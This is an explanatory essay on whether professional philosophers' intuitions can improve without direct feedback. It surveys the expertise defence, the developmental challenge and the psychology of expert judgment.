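# Can Philosophers Improve Their Intuitions Without Direct Feedback?

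## What is an expert intuition, and how does feedback produce one?

An intuition is a judgment that seems right at once, without conscious inference. Nurses, firefighters and chess players rely on intuitions in their work, and philosophers use them to test theories about knowledge, morality and the mind. A nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack soon learns whether the patient had one. But when a philosopher judges it wrong to push a man off a footbridge, even though his body would stop a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people, nothing that happens afterwards shows whether the judgment was right. Since about 2010, philosophers have argued over whether training can still improve their intuitions, and much of the argument has been about feedback.

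The nurse example comes from Steve Clarke, and Theodore Bach quotes it in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status…* while arguing against him. The nurse gets direct feedback from the patient's heart, meaning a clear, prompt and reliable sign that a particular judgment was right or wrong. She can also ask other nurses whether they share her hunch. Their answers are indirect feedback, which bears on the quality of a judgment without showing whether it was right, since the other nurses may be making the same mistake. Philosophers can ask their colleagues too, and they have other sources of indirect feedback. A theory built on an intuition may succeed or fail when people apply it in another field. Experiments may show that some type of intuition shifts with the wording of the question. An intuition may fit badly with its owner's other beliefs. The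 dispute is over whether indirect feedback can train a philosopher's intuitions as direct feedback trains the nurse's.

### Testing theories against cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012, revised 2024) includes among its examples the claim that it is wrong to torture a sentient being for fun. Few readers infer that claim from premises; it just seems true. Philosophers use such judgments in the method of cases, in which they test a theory against intuitions about real or imagined cases. Act utilitarianism, for instance, holds that the right action is the one that maximises well-being. It appears to imply that a surgeon should secretly kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. The intuition that the surgeon must not do this counts as evidence against the theory, though a utilitarian may try to explain the intuition away.

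In epistemology, the study of knowledge, the best-known case is Edmund Gettier's from 1963. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief was true and justified, yet it seems clear that he did not know it, so knowledge cannot simply be justified true belief.

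A nurse's hunch and the verdict on Smith may not be the same sort of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry sets aside the hunches of nurses and firefighters because it assumes that philosophical intuitions are a separate psychological kind. David Lewis thought that intuitions were opinions. Other philosophers take them to be a distinct conscious state in which a proposition seems true. Bach works with the view that an intuition expresses a theory the person has absorbed, which critics of philosophical expertise are also willing to grant. If that is right, the psychology of expertise applies fairly directly to philosophers, because a nurse's trained judgment also comes from something absorbed. If philosophical intuitions are a separate kind, the comparison is weaker, but anyone who says that training improves them still has to explain how.

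An intuition can also persist after a person stops believing it. The two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal, and Shelly Kagan has raised the possibility that some moral intuitions persist in the same way. So improvement could mean at least two things. A philosopher might come to have better intuitions, or might keep the old ones and get better at telling which to discount.

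Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch deny that philosophers use intuitions as evidence at all. On their reading of the famous thought experiments, the author gives arguments for the verdict, and the verdict rests on those arguments. Timothy Williamson is also sceptical, and reports finding in himself no special state of "seeming" beyond an inclination to believe. Their opponents answer that an author can argue for a verdict and still rely on the fact that it seems right, and that much reasoning about cases looks like a search for the theory that best explains a set of intuitive verdicts. That answer seems right about at least some of the practice. The question of training remains even if philosophers make no use of intuitions. Bach, in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise* (2019), points out that one can still ask whether professional philosophers build better theories than beginners do, and that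 a theorist needs a way of finding out about mistakes just as much as someone who relies on intuition does.

### The expertise defence

Experiments made the question of training pressing. From 2001 on, Jonathan Weinberg and other experimental philosophers gave philosophers' cases to undergraduates and reported that the answers varied with things that should make no difference, such as the respondents' cultural background or the order of the cases. If intuitions depend on such things, they look like poor evidence for or against a theory. This challenge has since weakened somewhat. Quite a few of the reported differences between cultures and between men and women have not held up in later studies, and Joshua Knobe argued in 2021 that intuitions are surprisingly stable across groups and across the circumstances in which people answer.

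Steven Hales, Kirk Ludwig, Timothy Williamson and others gave a different reply, known as the expertise defence. They argued that experiments on lay people do not discredit philosophers' intuitions, because philosophers are trained, just as a beginner's guesses about a chess position are no evidence against a grandmaster's. This reply works only if philosophical training makes intuitions more accurate, and not just more uniform or more confident. Experimenters have tested professional philosophers to find out whether it does. A second line of attack, the developmental challenge, is that philosophers lack the feedback that produces reliable expert intuition in other fields. Assessing that argument means starting with those fields.

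### How experts come by good intuitions

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong, while Gary Klein largely studied professionals, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often very good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they tried to identify where they disagreed and found that they agreed on most issues.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both accept the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is nothing more than recognition. A cue in the situation brings up information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Simon and William Chase developed this account for chess. They estimated that masters can recognise between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns on sight, which strong players take about a decade to learn, and that this is how a master sees a good move without working through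 all the alternatives. Klein and his colleagues found something similar in fire commanders. Most came up with one option, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if it seemed workable, although the researchers had expected them to choose between two.

Experts can recognize a situation without knowing how they do it. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how. Researchers identified the cues by going through specific incidents with them. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. So an intuition may have value even if the person who has it cannot defend it, which is encouraging for philosophers. But the researchers had reason to trust the nurses because blood tests confirmed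 their judgments, not because the nurses felt they were right.

Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to contain valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them. A burning building that is about to collapse probably gives off early signs. Public information almost certainly contains no valid cues to a share's future price, because the price would already reflect them. An environment can be regular enough even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker players never know what the next card will be, yet some bets are reliably better than others and players can learn which. Kahneman and Klein think learning the cues takes long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. They expect people with enough talent to develop skill eventually if the environment offers both valid cues and good feedback.

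Ethics may meet the regularity condition. Many philosophers find it intuitive that two actions exactly alike in every non-moral respect must also be alike morally. If they are right, and if there are moral truths at all, then the wrongness of an act depends in some orderly way on features such as harm and consent. Ethics has more trouble with the other condition, the chance to learn, because a person who never finds out which past verdicts were correct has no obvious way of learning that connection, however orderly it is.

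### Why confidence is a bad guide

Philosophers feel sure of many of their verdicts, but Kahneman and Klein argue that such confidence is weak evidence that a judgment is correct. When a question comes up, one answer usually comes to mind without any sign of its source. It may come from years of accurate learning or from a shortcut, such as answering an easier question in place of the hard one, and the two feel the same.

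A puzzle studied by Shane Frederick shows how strong the feeling can be without any skill behind it. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did around 90 percent at somewhat less selective universities, although checking the answer takes a few seconds.

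Part of the explanation is that confidence depends much more on how coherent the available information is than on how good it is. Several pieces of weak evidence that all point the same way can produce a very firm conviction. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt that he knew each one and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the officer school indicated that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

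The engineers and weather forecasters Klein discusses typically decline to judge matters outside their competence. They also work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error, which suggests that people also learn from feedback when to be confident, and that confidence cannot replace feedback. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise ignoring the judge's state of mind and asking how predictable the environment is and what opportunity the judge has had to learn it. By that standard, an experienced ethicist's sense that a verdict is obvious does not show that experience has made the ethicist good at such verdicts.

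Skill also tends to be uneven. An auditor may be expert on "hard" data such as accounts receivable and much weaker on signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein believe that this is the rule in the professions. It is a reason for care with the expertise defence, because a philosopher's evident skill at finding flaws in an argument, which a logician can check, need not carry over to judging whether an imagined act is wrong.

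### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, where people learn well from experience, from wicked ones, where they learn badly. Feedback in a kind environment is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the judgments that led to them, while feedback in a wicked one is poor, misleading or missing. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, make the distinction more precise by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where they apply what they learned. The environment is kind when the two match, apart from random error, and wicked when they differ systematically.

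Their example of a kind environment is a personnel manager who selects job candidates with a test. Test scores have correlated with good performance among past candidates, and the new candidates resemble the old ones, so the manager's expectations are about right. Hogarth's example of a wicked environment is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before symptoms were obvious. The physician made these diagnoses by feeling patients' tongues, and the predictions invariably came true because the physician was spreading the disease by hand from one patient to the next.

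The physician received plenty of feedback, all of it confirming. This is why wicked environments are worse than environments that give no feedback, and they arise easily. Suppose the personnel manager hires only people who score above ten on the test. Nobody then sees how the rejected candidates would have performed, so the manager cannot discover that the cut-off is pointless. If the company also gives its new recruits excellent mentors, they will do well however poorly the test predicts performance, and the manager will credit the test. There are therefore two separate worries about philosophers. They may receive no feedback on their intuitions, or they may receive a good deal of approval from teachers and colleagues who share the same intuitions for the same bad reasons.

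### Fields with good and poor experts

James Shanteau asked which occupations produce good judges. In this literature, experts are the people whom their profession recognises as highly able. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, also require superior, reproducible performance, but they note that not all researchers do. It makes sense to speak of poor experts only if recognition is enough to make someone an expert.

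*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) reviewed the existing evidence, and Kahneman and Klein list its findings. Astronomers, mathematicians, accountants, test pilots, chess masters and people who judge livestock or soil showed real expertise. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Shanteau attributed the difference to the tasks: good experts tended to work on tasks with predictable outcomes, good feedback, and objects that don't change while being studied. Shanteau also thought this explained why two groups of researchers had reached opposite opinions of experts, since one group had mostly studied people such as clinical psychologists and the other had mostly studied physicists.

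Philosophers are on neither list, and the lists support only limited inferences about them because the favourable features occur together. Soil, for example, is both stable and easy to test, so comparing occupations cannot by itself show how much of a soil judge's skill comes from feedback. Mathematicians cannot observe in the physical world that a theorem is false, yet they catch their errors because they can check whether a proof is valid. Direct feedback can evidently come from a formal system as well as from events. Ethics has arguments, but it has no agreed procedure of that kind for settling whether one may push the man off the footbridge.

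### Better than whom?

The claim that experts in some field "do badly" can mean that they are no better than novices, that they are worse than a statistical formula, or that they are usually wrong. Writers on expertise often shift between these meanings, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In Philip Tetlock's long study, highly educated specialists made long-term forecasts of political events and did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the environment, not the specialists, because they think large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead.

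Parole decisions in Pennsylvania are a standard example of a formula predicting better than experts. Bach describes a procedure in which prison staff, a case analyst and an interviewer each made a recommendation in turn before the parole board decided, all considering whether the prisoner would offend again. Follow-up research found that the four steps together predicted reoffending poorly. A formula with only three variables (the number of previous convictions, the type of offence, and how often the prisoner had broken prison rules) was significantly more accurate and far cheaper. Slow feedback is a large part of the reason. The people who made the predictions often never learned how a released prisoner turned out, and when they did, it was years later, after they had moved on.

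Such results are common. William Grove and colleagues collected 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine, that compared human judgment with a formula. The formula did better in 63, the humans did better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. We can infer little from this about novices, whom the formula might have beaten by more. In one study of stock pickers, the professionals did worse than statistical models but better than beginners. Kahneman and Klein remark that the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians.

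Whether a judgment is accurate is a separate question, as Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease shows. Expert doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients, all of whom later died, and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, and some of the correlations were in the wrong direction. But when Einhorn put the doctors' codings into a statistical model, it did predict survival. The doctors knew which features to look at but could not combine them into an overall rating that did so.

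Bach finds this somewhat reassuring for philosophers. Much of philosophy consists in working out which considerations are relevant to a question, and nobody has a formula for that, so the many cases in which formulas outperform human experts have no real parallel in philosophy. Bach is right that critics should not treat those cases as showing that experts are no better than beginners. The reassurance is limited, though, because Tetlock compared experts directly with novices and found the experts no better. Also, Einhorn could tell that the doctors had picked out the right features only because the patients' survival times were on record.

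How good philosophers' intuitions must be depends on how they are used. The expertise defence might require only that they be better than novices' intuitions. Michael Devitt has argued that they need only be better in general, even if irrelevant influences affect them just as much. Chess offers some support for this, since seeing an unrelated problem first can make a master miss the right solution to the next one, yet masters still understand chess better than beginners. The method of cases requires more, because it uses intuitions as evidence against theories, and being better than a beginner's may not make an intuition strong enough evidence. Suppose that philosophers were right in about 55 percent of hard cases and beginners in about 50, and that each group was equally likely to misjudge wrong acts and permissible ones. A philosopher's verdict that an act is wrong would then multiply the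 odds that it is wrong by about 1.2 (0.55 divided by 0.45). If philosophers were right 95 percent of the time, the factor would be 19.

Nobody can measure which of these figures is closer, and moral philosophers get even less feedback than parole boards do. A parole official who reads that a released prisoner has committed another crime knows that the prediction failed, even if the news comes late. Moral philosophers don't agree on any event that would show that an intuition was wrong.

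## Why do critics say that ethics gives no usable feedback?

Critics of the expertise defence base an argument called the developmental challenge on this lack of an agreed test. Between 2010 and 2013, Jonathan Weinberg and three colleagues published one version, and Steve Clarke and Jesper Ryberg each published another.

### Better concepts, better theories or better skills

In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) searched the psychology of expertise for something philosophers might gain from training that would protect them from the mistakes undergraduates make. They considered better concepts, better theories and greater skill with hypothetical cases, and found no good reason to think that any of these protects philosophers in this way.

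A philosopher's concepts might help them notice the features of a case that matter. Someone who distinguishes doing harm from allowing it will notice, for example, that the man on the footbridge dies because somebody pushes him, while the five on the track would die because nobody stopped the trolley. But concepts can also lead philosophers to focus on the wrong features. Meteorologists and livestock judges see a huge number of cases and quickly get clear feedback on whether they were right, which helps them refine their concepts to pick out the features that matter. Weinberg and colleagues found nothing like that amount of feedback in philosophy.

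Theories raise the same problem. A philosopher may have absorbed a theory so thoroughly that its verdicts come to mind without conscious inference, but then the intuitions are only as good as the theory and cannot be used to test it. If a utilitarian finds it intuitive that the surgeon may kill one patient to save five, but only because they have absorbed utilitarianism, the intuition is not further evidence for the theory.

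Skill with hypothetical cases seems more promising, since beginners often resist the terms of a thought experiment and ask whether the trolley might stop by itself. But Weinberg and colleagues argue that the expertise defence requires philosophers' skill to protect them from the particular influences that the experiments revealed. A person can keep every stipulation of a case in mind and still answer differently because of the case they considered just before.

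They conclude only that nobody has yet given a good reason to believe that training protects philosophers' intuitions, so philosophers should stop appealing to their training. They add that experts in almost any field will think their feedback is good enough, and that in many respected fields the experts are wrong. They suspect that philosophers, too, are "mildly self-deceived".

### Clarke's generalisation from other professions

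Clarke (2013), in *Intuitions as Evidence, Philosophical Expertise and the Developmental Challenge*, reaches the stronger conclusion that professional philosophers are very unlikely to have developed accurate intuitions. Clarke argues that in every field researchers have studied where professionals acquired accurate intuitions, they had clear, reliable and timely feedback, which philosophers lack.

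Clarke argues that the burden of proof falls on those who defend philosophers' intuitions. Every professional philosopher started out as a non-philosopher, so anyone who says that philosophers now have reliable intuitions must explain how those intuitions improved. Timothy Williamson disagrees and places the burden on the critics. He argues that physicists would not stop their research to investigate their own laboratory skills just because untrained undergraduates are bad at experiments, and he sees no reason for philosophers to act differently. Clarke considers reforming philosophical practice to improve intuitions, but prefers that philosophers stop using them as evidence.

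Clarke generalises from professions that psychologists have studied to one they have not, and Bach argues that the work is not similar enough to support this. Most of the research concerns people who predict events, as the nurse does, or intervene in them, as a paramedic does when giving aspirin to prevent a heart attack. Other studies concern sorting things into categories fixed in advance. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, on whom Clarke relies, compared the work of clinical psychologists with experiments in which people sort cards by a rule that only the experimenter knows, such as putting blue triangles on the left. People can work out the rule if they hear "correct" or "incorrect" after each card, but struggle to without that feedback.

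Bach accepts that nobody gets good at such tasks without direct feedback, but denies that most philosophy consists of them. Rival accounts of what knowledge is do not predict different events. Similarly, psychological egoism, the theory that people always act from self-interest, does not predict that soldiers will never jump on grenades to save others. An egoist tries to explain such an act by the soldier's own interests. Bach thinks philosophers are mostly trying to form categories and unify what we know, and that success at this may come with a different kind of feedback.

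Bach's reply defends theory-building better than it defends intuitions. When a moral philosopher judges that pushing the man would be wrong, she puts an act into a category everybody already has. That looks much like sorting cards by a rule that no experimenter ever reveals, and the method of cases depends on such judgments. Bach also concedes that some philosophers recommend interventions, mainly in applied ethics and applied logic, and that the developmental challenge may be most persuasive there. So his reply is weakest for the philosophers whose judgments other people are most likely to act on.

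He also questions whether accurate judgment always requires direct feedback. When given a conditional probability problem about crude oil sales, a novice tends to recall another problem about crude oil, while an expert recalls one with the same structure, perhaps about soil erosion. The psychologist Dedre Gentner and colleagues found that people learn to see such structure by comparing examples, even when nobody tells them whether they are right. Securities analysts get poor feedback, yet they were better than novices at judging how a rare event, such as the death of a chief executive, would affect a share price. Philosophers spend much of their time comparing odd cases, so both findings are relevant to them.

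Bach himself notes, however, that carrying a structure over from one problem to another helps only if the claims that come with it are true. The researchers could also tell that the analysts had judged well only by checking their judgments against the market. Comparing cases may well teach philosophers which features to look at, but it is less clear that it teaches them to reach the right overall verdict, which is where the doctors in Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease failed.

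### Strong intuitions in beginners

Ryberg's 2013 version deals specifically with moral intuitions and contains two arguments. One uses a test of whether experience produced an intuition: show a beginner something unfamiliar in the field and see whether a verdict comes to mind. Beginners have vague intuitions at best about a difficult proof or a complicated chess position, so the expert's strong intuitions must come from experience. But people who have never studied philosophy have immediate and firm opinions about the footbridge case. Ryberg infers that philosophers' moral intuitions probably don't come from their training either.

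Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence* (2014), replies that this test would rule out expertise in physics, medicine and law. People readily predict how an object will move, diagnose themselves from a few symptoms and pronounce defendants guilty, yet physicists, doctors and judges are still experts. Rini admits that neither side has surveys to support these claims about lay people, but hers are hard to doubt.

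Experience can improve an ability that it did not create, and Rini thinks expertise works this way in such fields. Ryberg considers the possibility and compares it with exercise, which shapes a muscle without producing it. He rejects it for ethics, partly because he thinks experience cannot improve moral intuition. Rini's reply therefore succeeds against the test, but it leaves open whether anything in ethics can improve intuition as exercise shapes a muscle.

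The test might also give a different result in other areas of philosophy. Beginners often have no stable reaction to Newcomb's problem, in which a person must choose between taking one box and taking two after a very reliable predictor has filled the boxes according to the choice it expects. A specialist's firm intuition about it probably comes from training, although training does not guarantee that the intuition is accurate.

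### Checking intuitions by other means

Experience does not improve people's judgment if they never find out when they are wrong. Ryberg's other argument is that we can speak of experts in an activity only if it has some measure of quality, such as the validity of proofs in mathematics or victories in chess. Moral philosophers have no comparable record. In his view, those who reject a theory for its counterintuitive implications rarely discover later that they were right, because the intuition is usually what justifies the rejection. A philosopher who gives up act utilitarianism because of the surgeon case has only that intuition, and others like it, as evidence that the decision was right.

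Rini calls this the independence condition, which requires some way to assess judgments in a field other than by exercising the same capacity for judgment. She argues that ethics can meet it in one sense, because moral philosophers usually assess an intuition by how well it fits with other intuitions and with general principles. Ryberg could answer that those other intuitions come from the same capacity. Rini objects that this makes the condition too strong, because perception would fail it as well. We check one perception against other perceptions, yet we readily say that piano tuners and air traffic controllers have expert perception. She adds that physicists and doctors justify their observations and principles by how they cohere with other observations and principles, and that lawyers assess judgments against precedent.

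The comparison with physics does not quite work, because a physicist can test a hunch about how a liquid will behave by looking at the liquid, and what she sees can contradict the hunch. Rini responds in a note that observations may not be fully independent, because scientists may need their theories to describe what they observe. That is true, but physicists who hold a mistaken theory still observe things they did not expect. Perception also has more independent checks than Rini's argument suggests, since sight and touch can disagree, and a piano tuner can compare what she hears with the reading on an electronic meter.

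Law is much closer to ethics, because no observation shows that a court misread a constitution. But court judges were among the experts who did poorly in Shanteau's review, so a profession's judgments are not necessarily good just because it checks them against its own principles and precedents.

The same difficulty appears in arguments about calibration, which means checking a source against cases whose answers we already know. We can check a new thermometer in boiling water, but according to Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* (2024), Robert Cummins, Avner Baz, and Weinberg and his colleagues all hold that nobody can check philosophical intuitions this way. They conclude that we cannot rule out that theories built on intuitions mostly reflect quirks of our own minds. Easy cases, such as torturing someone for fun, are little help because nearly everyone gets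 them right, and that is weak evidence of how well someone will judge harder cases like the footbridge.

### Recognising success

Bach thinks that these arguments rest on an assumption that the critics mostly leave unstated. A chess player who believes that the aim is to get checkmated will not improve, even though every game ends with a clear result, because he takes his defeats for successes. From examples like this Bach derives the success-identification requirement, according to which a learner can use feedback only if the learner, or a teacher, can recognise success. Agreement in a field that a theory is successful does not meet the requirement, because everyone might be mistaken. Prizes and prestige do not meet it either, since astrologers also honour each other.

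With this requirement, Bach can state the sceptical argument in four lines:

1. Expert philosophers produce more accurate theories than novices only if they have had enough direct feedback.
2. They can have had such feedback only if they can recognise an accurate theory.
3. They cannot recognise an accurate theory.
4. So expert philosophers do not produce more accurate theories than novices.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the first three lines. Bach applies it to theories, but it also applies to intuitions if they express theories that a person has absorbed.

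The third line of argument is that parole boards, unlike philosophers, at least know what a failed prediction would be. Two philosophers who disagree about whether the mind is physical may not agree on what would settle the question. One points to science's record of explaining things physically, and the other points out that we can imagine a creature physically identical to a person but without consciousness. Faster or more frequent feedback would not help them, because they would interpret it differently.

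Most people who accept the third line probably do so because philosophers disagree so much. Weinberg and colleagues make exceptions for a few distinctions that they regard as real achievements, such as the one between using a word and mentioning it (Boston is large, but "Boston" has six letters). Bach asks what justifies these exceptions. A quack can give his pupils prompt and accurate feedback on the rules of snake-oil medicine, and they will become very good at following the rules even though the treatments don't work. Likewise, philosophers' skill in drawing a distinction doesn't prove that the distinction is a good one. Bach suspects that the exceptions look safe only because philosophers happen to agree about them.

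Bach then argues that disagreement does not support the third line. If a community cannot agree on which theories are accurate, the community as a whole does not know, but some of its members may, just as jazz flautists can play the flute although jazz musicians as a group cannot. Bach thinks that nearly all trained philosophers are good at procedural skills, such as analysing arguments, because their teachers could correct them. Expertise about content, which means having accurate theories, is harder to get, and probably only some philosophers have it. If so, we would expect the disagreement that we see.

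This is a good reply to the inference from disagreement, but Bach's further claim that philosophers would then be more accurate than novices on average does not follow. Suppose novices are right about half of the hard questions. Three philosophers in ten are right 90 percent of the time, and the other seven, trained in a mistaken school of thought, are right 40 percent of the time. The philosophers' average is 55 percent. If the seven are right only 30 percent of the time, the average falls to 48 percent, slightly below the novices'. Bach admits that undetected fashions in training could have had this effect and does not guarantee that they haven't.

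Even if some moral philosophers have excellent judgment, a reader who cannot tell which ones do gains little from it. The philosophers cannot tell by introspection either, since a mistaken verdict can feel as obvious as a correct one. Bach suggests that the explanatory power and simplicity of theories can serve as signs of success, which makes fit with other beliefs a possible source of feedback.

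### How much feedback do philosophers get?

James Andow thinks that the critics underestimate the feedback philosophers already have. Replying to Ryberg in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable* (2015), he argues that philosophers receive enough feedback about the quality of their intuitions, and that their experience in philosophy plausibly affects those intuitions. In *Why don't philosophers do their intuition practice?* (2019), he summarises his reasons. Philosophers consider many more thought experiments than novices do, and they receive feedback "in the form of indirect external corroboration". He names no other kind of feedback in the summary, but he gives this one as an example, so he may think there are others. He does not, however, rest his reply on conversation with colleagues or on the fit between beliefs.

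Andow grants that feedback in philosophy is rarely fast, unambiguous or completely reliable. He expects philosophers to improve somewhat, but not to be as far ahead of novices as meteorologists are. Ryberg had argued that ethics lacks the means for improvement, and that conclusion is too strong if philosophers get any feedback that tends to favour accurate intuitions. The expertise defence may need more than some improvement, however, because being slightly better than a beginner does not make a philosopher's verdict strong evidence. Andow himself rejects the expertise defence, although he thinks that philosophers' intuitions have probably improved.

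Andow finds it odd that philosophers who believe in trained intuition don't practise it the way musicians practise scales or mathematics students work through equations. They meet cases while learning or attacking a theory, but never go through a list of cases simply to practise having intuitions about them. If experience refines intuitions and the feedback is poor, Andow thinks philosophers should practise more than people in other fields. One explanation is that informal practice already gives them all the improvement they can get. Another is that drill without answers would be pointless. A textbook could print a thousand cases like the footbridge but not the solutions, and students who worked through them might only become quicker and more confident.

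Another reply doesn't depend on feedback on past verdicts. In *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, Lohmar points out that our future selves are more reliable on a moral question than we are now if they have prepared for it through epistemic activities, presumably including reading and reflection. He argues that moral philosophers are superior to other people in much the same way. The comparison is appealing because most of us trust our judgment more after a month of serious thought, even though nobody has shown us the answer. It is easiest to accept for conclusions that people reach by weighing arguments. It is less obvious that preparation also improves immediate reactions to new cases, which are what the method of cases uses.

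### Intuitions that predict nothing

So far both sides have treated an intuition as an attempt to get something right, and many intuitions are. A customer's sense that a salesman is cheating her and a student's feeling that a heavy ball must fall faster than a light one are each true or false. We can ask how often such intuitions are correct, and feedback can improve them. But someone who finds it appalling to push the man off the footbridge may be expressing what she cares about rather than estimating a fact she cannot yet observe. If so, her intuition can't be accurate or inaccurate, any more than her love for her children can.

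On this view, accuracy is the wrong standard for intuitions, so neither feedback nor training could make them more accurate. The developmental challenge and the expertise defence therefore both fail. A person's reaction to the surgeon who kills one patient to save five would show that she cannot accept act utilitarianism without giving up something that matters to her, but it would not be evidence that act utilitarianism is false.

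People can still be unclear about what they care about. Someone who objects to pushing the man only when she sees another case first has no settled commitment, and finding that out could help her reach one. Many moral intuitions also seem to rest partly on predictions. The surgeon's act may look wrong partly because we expect that people would find out and stop going to hospital, and ordinary evidence can test that prediction even if it can't test the rest of the intuition.

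### Hopeful and hopeless sources of evidence

Weinberg had proposed a more general standard in 2007. He wanted to criticise philosophers' use of intuitions without casting doubt on everything else, and the complaint that intuitions are sometimes wrong applies to eyesight as well. He therefore called a source "hopeful" to the extent that we can detect and correct its errors, and argued that we should not trust a source that badly lacks hopefulness, even if it happens to be reliable. Perrin's *The Failure of Hope as an Epistemic Standard* lists Weinberg's four signs of a hopeful source: external corroboration, detectability of margins, theoretical illumination and internal coherence. Weinberg used these signs against philosophers' appeals to intuition. But they also describe ways in which indirect feedback might reach an intuition, since we can ask whether philosophers could get what he found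 missing.

External corroboration is agreement with other sources. Touch can confirm what we see, and so can a prediction from a well-tested theory. Weinberg doubts that any field outside philosophy can confirm philosophical intuitions in this way. Perhaps none can confirm them one at a time, but if a theory that rests partly on intuitions proves useful in another field, that counts somewhat in favour of the intuitions, without showing which were right.

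Detectability of margins is our ability to tell when a source becomes unreliable. People know, for example, that they see badly in fog or in the dark. Weinberg complains that philosophers have no standard way to report how tentative an intuition is, and that nobody knows whether intuitions work for cases as strange as a creature physically identical to us but without consciousness. Experiments that show which kinds of case produce unstable answers would help to find the limits. Philosophers could then learn to distrust their intuitions about a whole class of cases without learning the right answer to any of them.

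Eyesight also has what Weinberg calls theoretical illumination, meaning that scientists understand how eyes work and so why they fail. They have no comparable account of philosophical intuition. Psychologists who study how moral intuitions arise may be able to supply part of one. For example, they might show that some group of intuitions responds to a feature we regard as morally irrelevant.

Weinberg calls a source internally coherent if it gives the same answers at different times and to different people. This is why the reported cultural differences over Gettier's cases worried him, though later work has weakened that evidence. Inconsistency is informative even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose that each case has one right verdict, either "wrong" or "permissible", however it is presented. If a philosopher judges the same cases twice and reverses herself on 30 percent of them,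 one verdict in each reversed pair is right and the other is mistaken, so between 15 and 85 percent of all her verdicts are right. Perfect consistency would be less informative, since a philosopher who never reversed herself could be right every time or wrong every time.

Weinberg says that hopefulness often depends less on the source than on how people use it. He counts logical and mathematical intuitions as hopeful because people regularly check them against intuitions of other kinds. Philosophers might therefore make their moral intuitions more hopeful through new habits, such as recording their verdicts and returning to the same cases a year later in a different order.

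Some philosophers reject the standard altogether. Thomas Grundmann (2010) and Jessica Brown (2013) object that a source can be good evidence without being hopeful. Perrin argues for a similar conclusion, claiming that perception does no better than intuition on most of Weinberg's signs. A colour-blind man sees a red fire engine as brown, so perceivers disagree. People are often sure they saw something they did not see, so they cannot always detect the margins where perception becomes unreliable. They also check their senses mainly with their senses. As for theoretical illumination, people rightly trusted their eyes long before anyone could explain vision, and they had to use their eyes to develop the explanation.

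The colour-blind man is a poor example for Perrin, because a test for colour blindness can teach him which of his colour judgments to distrust. Perrin also says that philosophers already detect the margins of intuition, because they can tell a strong intuition from an unclear one. But Kahneman and Klein found that this kind of signal, the strength of a feeling, is misleading. The point about vision before science is much stronger, and it seems to show that a source can be good evidence before anyone understands how it works.

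Weinberg's signs may matter more to whether anyone can improve a source than to whether it counts as evidence. Even for improving a source, understanding how it works may not be essential. Craftsmen in Italy were making spectacles some three hundred years before Kepler explained how the eye forms an image. They managed without a theory of vision because their customers could tell when a page was blurred and when a lens had made it clear.

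## Can applying a theory outside philosophy test the intuitions behind it?

The people who bought those spectacles could not grind a lens, but they found out whether the maker had ground it well. People outside philosophy also use philosophers' work. Biologists use distinctions that philosophers drew by thinking about imaginary cases, courts rely on ideas about causation and responsibility, and people occasionally try to live by an ethical theory. If an idea works when others use it, that would be a form of the external corroboration that Weinberg doubted philosophers could get.

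### Direct and indirect corroboration

In *The Critique from Experimental Philosophy*, Seeger argues that Weinberg conflated direct and indirect corroboration. Corroboration is direct when another source confirms the same judgment, as touch can confirm what we see. It is indirect when people successfully apply a source's results in another field. Weinberg's example of indirect corroboration is mathematics and logic, which almost every science uses successfully.

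Seeger then offers Weinberg a choice. The first option is to say that only direct corroboration counts. Weinberg seems to assume this, because he argues that intuition is the only source of evidence on philosophical questions and concludes that nothing external can corroborate it. But then intuitions about logic can't be corroborated either, since nothing other than intuition seems able to directly confirm that if a statement is true, its negation is false. Anyone who gives up such intuitions gives up the means of arguing for anything, including Weinberg's conclusion. And if intuition is both untrustworthy and the only source, nobody has trustworthy evidence on any philosophical question. This is a much broader scepticism than Weinberg wanted, since his target was mainly intuitions about outlandish cases. Weinberg could retreat to saying that nobody has found another source so far. Seeger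 accepts that this avoids the problem, but it reduces an objection in principle to a complaint that philosophers haven't looked hard enough.

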